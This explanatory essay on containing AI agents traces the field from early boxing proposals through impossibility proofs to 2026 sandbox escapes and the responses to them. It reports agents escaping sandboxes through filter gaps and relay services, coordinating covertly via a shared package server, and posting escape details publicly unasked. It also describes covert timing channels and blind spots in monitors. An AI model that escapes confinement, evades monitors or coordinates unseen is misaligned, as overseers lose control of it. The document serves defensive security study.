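In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered confining an AI to a simulated world that leaked no information. He concluded that such a world would be pointless, because people have to observe the AI to get any use from it, and what they observe can influence them. Lampson's readers made much the same objection to total isolation.

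The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2012) therefore tried to limit what an AI could communicate. He classified communication with an AI by how much information it shared, and proposed restricting the AI to questions with a few fixed answers. According to *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), he also thought that nobody should let the AI out under any circumstances.

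Twenty yes-or-no answers carry at most 20 bits. That is enough to select one of about a million messages agreed in advance, but not to spell out a persuasive argument. However, the limit applies only to the channel the designer knows about. If the AI can vary how long it takes to answer, it can use the delays as a covert second channel, which can carry a short secret even if it is slow.

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined a less restricted design, an "oracle" AI that affects the world only by answering questions. They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still dangerous. An open-ended answer can manipulate the person reading it, who can also act on the AI's behalf, for instance by running a program it wrote.

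All these designs assumed that the AI could act only through a person. Developers of agents have mostly dropped that assumption, since an agent runs its own commands and a person approves at most some of them.

### Containers for experiments

In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy moved the discussion to ordinary computer security. They expected the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks, to appear in an experiment, perhaps by surprise. They wanted a container in which researchers could test it safely.

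Their main example is an AI trained to get a high score in *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have found bugs in the game that let them run their own code and set the score to the largest number the game can store. An AI might find the same bugs, then discover that the software running the game could record an even higher number, and break into that too. It would then be running code on a real server, although its only goal was a high score.

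Babcock and colleagues inferred from this that an AI which knows it is being tested will probably want to pass and to take control of the test environment, and that it would look for security flaws to help it do so. OpenAI's agents behaved much like this ten years later. The prediction means that researchers may need to run a dangerous test to find out whether testing is dangerous.

The container they wanted had to block the internet, stop the AI from altering its logs, let researchers repeat a run exactly, and return the hardware to a clean state afterwards. It also had to prevent simultaneous experiments from communicating and stop the AI from storing information between tests. OpenAI's shared package server failed to do either of these last two things.

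A longer paper, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017), divides the work into seven subproblems.

| Subproblem | What designers have to work out |
|---|---|
| Threat modelling | What the AI might want and be able to do |
| Security against usability | How much inconvenience the danger justifies |
| Concrete mechanisms | Which existing tools to combine, and how |
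| Sensitive information | What the AI should not learn about its container or its keepers |
| Human factors | How to protect staff and outsiders from manipulation and mistakes |
| Tripwires | Which signs of trouble should shut the AI down automatically |
| Graceful degradation | How to stay secure when one part fails |

The second subproblem affects all the others. Babcock and colleagues sort containment by cost into light, medium and heavy. Heavy containment includes Yampolskiy's restricted answers and a data centre that is very hard to reach. Medium containment includes live supervision by an outside system, with regular drills. Light containment includes virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes. In the 2017 paper, Babcock and colleagues consider these light measures unlikely to hold a superintelligent AI, and they predict that a group racing competitors will not accept heavy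 containment. Most of the protection around agents in 2026 was light by this classification.

If containment interferes too much with the work, a researcher may break something important to work around it. Even physical disconnection can fail this way, because developers may add a connection to solve a technical problem. Disconnecting the computer also does not protect the logs or the test results.

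Babcock and colleagues suggested keeping sensitive information away from the AI, including manuals for the container's software and books on psychology and security. That advice is now hard to follow because developers train models on much of the public internet, so training has probably exposed a model to such material before anyone puts it in a sandbox.

Tripwires have become easier to build. The 2017 paper distinguishes technical tripwires, which detect events such as code running where it should not, from semantic ones, which detect a plan to deceive. Semantic tripwires seemed impossible to design before anyone knew how an advanced AI would work. Many models now write out their reasoning, which a monitor can read. Babcock and colleagues also warned that developers might ignore a tripwire after too many false alarms. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff investigated a genuine alarm and let the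 test continue.

For graceful degradation, they proposed using different kinds of layers, so that one flaw would not defeat them all. They would put detectors in the outer layers, where the AI would find them harder to reach. They intended containment as a temporary measure to keep people safe while they developed an AI that would not need it.

### The argument that containment is impossible

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no one can build a perfect container for a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than the best human minds. They start from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

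They call a superintelligence containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a checker that takes any program and its input and always determines correctly whether running them will cause harm. The proof shows that this checker cannot exist:

1. Suppose that it does exist, and choose any program *T* with an input *I*.
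2. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches its harmful step only if *T* stops.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether *T* stops.
5. This would solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*, which Turing proved impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program on any input, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. Predicting its behaviour is then at least as hard as predicting the behaviour of any other program.

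The mathematics is sound, and similar arguments still appear. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) relies on Rice's theorem, which extends the result to any non-trivial property of what a program computes.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, objects that engineers need to judge only the program they have built, not every possible program. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

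An example in the paper's 2016 preprint illustrates this objection, though it was meant to show how hard prediction is. The preprint describes about 40 tiny programs, each with five internal states, that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, even though the general problem is undecidable.

CSER adds that developers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) similarly propose building an AI from a limited set of operations already proven to be aligned, and requiring it always to stop. Neither idea helps much with a desktop agent, because it works by writing and running new programs and its model comes from training.

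### Refusing more than necessary

A better answer for agents is that a sandbox does not have to predict what a program will do. The definition of "containable" requires a controller to stop every harmful action and allow every harmless one. A controller that refuses everything meets the first requirement without predicting anything. The proof itself relies on the assumption that running *T* does no harm while *T* is isolated from the outside world.

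A useful sandbox allows some actions without perfectly separating safe ones from harmful ones. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, distinguishes between checking a program before it runs and monitoring it as it runs. One of its examples is a policy that protects the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts.

No checker can determine in advance, for every possible program, whether it will ever write to the boot sector. This follows from the same proof, with that write as the harmful step. But a monitor can examine each attempted write and stop the program before it changes the boot sector. This works for every program, including those whose behaviour nobody could have predicted.

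Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that approximate methods can help in practice, but say that a small rate of error will always remain when people decide whether a machine is harmful. A sandbox's designer can choose which errors to accept. If the sandbox refuses any action it cannot show to be permitted, its mistakes will mostly consist of blocking harmless actions.

A monitor can block a forbidden action only if it can recognise it. It can recognise a write to a particular part of a disk, but not "harm to humans". The designer therefore has to write rules about files, addresses and commands instead, and these rules will still allow some harmful actions. Hamlen and colleagues point out that a monitor can also fail because it cannot observe the events that matter, however much computing power it has. For example, a monitor that watched only file access would miss Lampson's service, which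 leaked data by changing the load on the machine.

The agents that escaped in 2026 used software flaws, open connections and overly broad exceptions. None of the escapes depended on a question being undecidable, so the 2016 preprint's practical warning is more relevant than its theorem. People run billions of programs every day without proof of safety, and experience gives them good reason for confidence. But they have no such experience with a system much more capable than themselves.

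### What AI control asks of a sandbox

AI control is the study of measures meant to keep an AI system safe even if it is trying to get around them. Under AI control proposals, a sandbox has to contain a system that is trying to escape, and people have to notice if the sandbox fails.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, makes both demands of sandboxes for ordinary agents. CoSAI (2026) recommends treating an agent as an insider threat, like an employee who already has access to the company's secrets and code. The comparison is about what the agent can do, whatever its intentions. The agent should therefore have no part in enforcing its own confinement.

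CoSAI describes tests of nine leading models in a sandbox that combined several Linux protections. Some models found a gap in the system call filter that the kernel's documentation had warned about for a decade. They then used the sandbox's only permitted connection, which led to the service that runs the model. That service could search the web and fetch pages, so it relayed their requests to the internet. Newer models did not find the gap, but CoSAI warns against relying on this because other developers may train their models differently and users can remove a model's safeguards.

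An escape that Anthropic reported in April 2026 shows why the second demand matters. A simulated user had asked Claude Mythos Preview to break out of its container and send a message. The model succeeded, and the researcher learned of the escape from its unexpected email rather than from an alarm. The model also posted details of its method on public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. Anthropic stressed that the model had not reached any internal system or its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

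CoSAI wants containment that "fails loudly". A sandbox should raise an alert when an agent keeps making forbidden requests or tries to change the sandbox's settings, even if the sandbox blocks every attempt. Its records should be stored where the agent cannot write, in a form that reveals any later changes. CoSAI also recommends testing the restrictions before each run, for example by confirming that forbidden network connections fail.

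### OpenAI's plan of repair

The plan that OpenAI published after the Hugging Face incident similarly assumes that an agent may gain control of a run, a service or a whole machine, perhaps through a previously unknown flaw. It aims to stop the damage from spreading.

Its first part is *confined execution*. High-risk or untrusted code from models must now run in virtual machines; many runs previously used containers. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services this code can reach, so that they are not an easier way out. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes Dinaburg's warning that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain a capable hacking agent, and OpenAI does not rely on one alone.

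The second part is *independent layers*. One set of network controls surrounds each sandbox, and another surrounds the group of machines it runs on. Further controls are meant to keep a compromised service from changing its own network rules. High-risk runs are not allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another system, except through a central service that supplies stored copies of pages.

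OpenAI is also developing *automated testing*, in which its own models regularly attack the research environment, because settings change often and several harmless-looking changes can combine to open a gap. The last part is *monitoring*, with more sensors on each machine, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and tools for stopping a whole class of tests at once. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

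| Measure | Route it closes or narrows | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines | Shared kernel | The hypervisor, the hardware and any service within reach |
| Restricted supporting services | Shared services | Services that several runs still need |
| Short list of approved destinations | Overbroad network exceptions | Whatever each destination lets an agent do |
| Two layers of network control | Errors in one layer | Exceptions that both layers contain |
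| Automated attacks | Coding errors and wrong settings | Flaws that the attacking models miss |
| Monitoring and shutdown | No route, but they can cut an escape short | Anything the agent does before it is stopped |

The benefit of two layers depends on whether they fail independently. If each lets through one forbidden connection in 100 and their failures are unrelated, both will let through the same connection only once in 10,000 attempts. But if both allow traffic to the same package server, an agent that can misuse that server gets past both every time. OpenAI's plan to restrict the supporting services is therefore at least as important as the second layer.

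The September escape soon tested the plan. An alarm and a human response came well within OpenAI's target, but the network filter had a gap and the automatic shutdown failed. A monitor does not block any escape route by itself, so its value depends on a reliable way to stop the agent.

The containment measures do not cover permissions granted by users, because research agents usually have no user to ask. Companies that make desktop agents can copy most of the plan, but they will have to handle those permissions separately.

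### Messages between separate sandboxes

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, considers what would happen if ordinary agents passed instructions to one another as OpenAI's agents did. He is concerned about a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next.

In a passage that Willison quotes, Green says such a worm would need a message that takes control of an agent and an agent that will pass the message on. On OpenAI's package server, instructions from agents in other sandboxes had already changed what the recipients did. Green points out that personal agents could influence one another in the same way through email, Slack, WhatsApp or shared documents.

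One sandboxed agent could email another even if both sandboxes enforced their policies perfectly, because the first agent would be allowed to send email and the second to read it. No code would have to cross a sandbox boundary. Lampson's rule of transitivity requires anything a confined program communicates with to be confined or trusted too. Two sandboxes that can both write to and read from the same service therefore do not confine their agents separately.

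A worm spreads faster the more often agents obey its messages, but it grows only if each captured agent captures more than one other on average. If one message in 1,000 succeeds, about the rate for single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's benchmark, each captured agent has to reach more than 1,000 others. If one in 20 succeeds, it has to reach just over 20, which an agent with access to a company's mailing lists could easily do.

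The evidence for such a worm is still incomplete. According to Green, OpenAI researchers have shown that models will pass on self-copying instructions, but nobody has seen such an attack outside a test. OpenAI's agents were also working on similar tasks and had a reason to help one another, while a stranger's email agent may have no such reason.

Stronger containment of each agent would not stop messages from spreading between agents this way. Preventing agents from writing where unrelated agents read would help, and OpenAI is trying to do this for its research, but email cannot work under that restriction. OpenAI also plans to train its models to resist instructions from unverified channels and to treat unauthorised coordination between runs as a reason to alert staff. These measures may slow a worm, but training does not guarantee that a model will resist, and an alert may come after the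 message has spread.

### Proving the boundary

Some of the errors in this history might disappear if AI made it easy to prove that software is correct. A proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones someone tested. The standard example of software proved correct is seL4, a small operating system kernel based on capabilities like Hardy's, which took about 20 person-years to verify.

If AI models could write such proofs, the work might take far less time. A computer can check a proof, so nobody would have to trust the model that wrote it.

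A proof's value depends on the property it covers. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel's code does what a detailed specification requires. A proof that takes less work might cover only a narrow property, such as that a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Many such proofs would not match the work done on seL4, but if AI made them easy to produce, developers would no longer have to reserve verification for a few exceptional programs.

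Proving that a program has no memory errors could have ruled out the VENOM flaw, which let a guest write past the end of a block of memory. It would not have ruled out the runc flaws, which were mistakes in logic, or the flaw that first gave agents control of OpenAI's package server, which accepted a forged login token. Preventing those errors requires specifying who may do what and proving that the whole program follows that specification.

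Even a complete proof depends on what people choose to specify. Millen's proof about an experimental kernel did not cover signals sent through the disk quota. The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works as described, so it does not rule out leaks such as Spectre. A sandbox for agents also relies on proxies, package servers and cloud services, most of them far larger than seL4.

A proof shows only that a program follows its policy, so it can't rule out harm from the exceptions and permissions the policy allows. Anthropic's proxy correctly allowed traffic to an approved address, and an attacker used that address to steal files. The first message board on OpenAI's package server used permissions that OpenAI had granted. If a user gives an agent access to a folder of tax returns, a verified sandbox will let the agent read them.

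Verified isolation would still be worth having, because it would remove many of the flaws that agents have become good at finding and let designers concentrate on the policy. That could matter a great deal for research environments, where the policy can be strict.

### Openings that the work requires

Another argument against stronger containment is that an agent needs these openings to be useful. Babcock and colleagues expected competition to rule out heavy containment, and Anthropic's experience supports them. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and this made its developers more productive. Anthropic writes that it would have refused such access outright a year earlier. As agents do more of the work of people and teams, organizations lose more by not using them.

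This is a good argument against total isolation, but it does not justify every opening. An agent that installs software needs to read packages, but not to leave messages for other agents. Existing services may not offer such a narrow permission. On OpenAI's rebuilt server, even the minimal rights for installing packages were enough to create a new message board, so OpenAI had to restrict or replace the service itself.

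A case that CoSAI describes shows how the access an agent needs can be narrowed. In August 2026 an Australian's personal agent was booking a gym class. The booking service let any customer cancel anyone's reservation, and the agent cancelled a stranger's. It had not escaped from anything, and no sandbox that let it use the booking service would have stopped it. There was no rule limiting it to changing its own user's bookings. CoSAI argues that permission should specify which service an agent may contact, whose data it may act on and what it may do. An agent that hands work to another agent should give it no more authority than it has itself.

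Under such a rule, the agent could still book classes, so the user would lose nothing. But the gym's software has to enforce the rule, and the agent's maker does not control that software. Other openings are harder to narrow. An agent that answers email has to read messages from strangers and send replies, and a rule about whose mailbox it may use does not help it judge which messages to believe.
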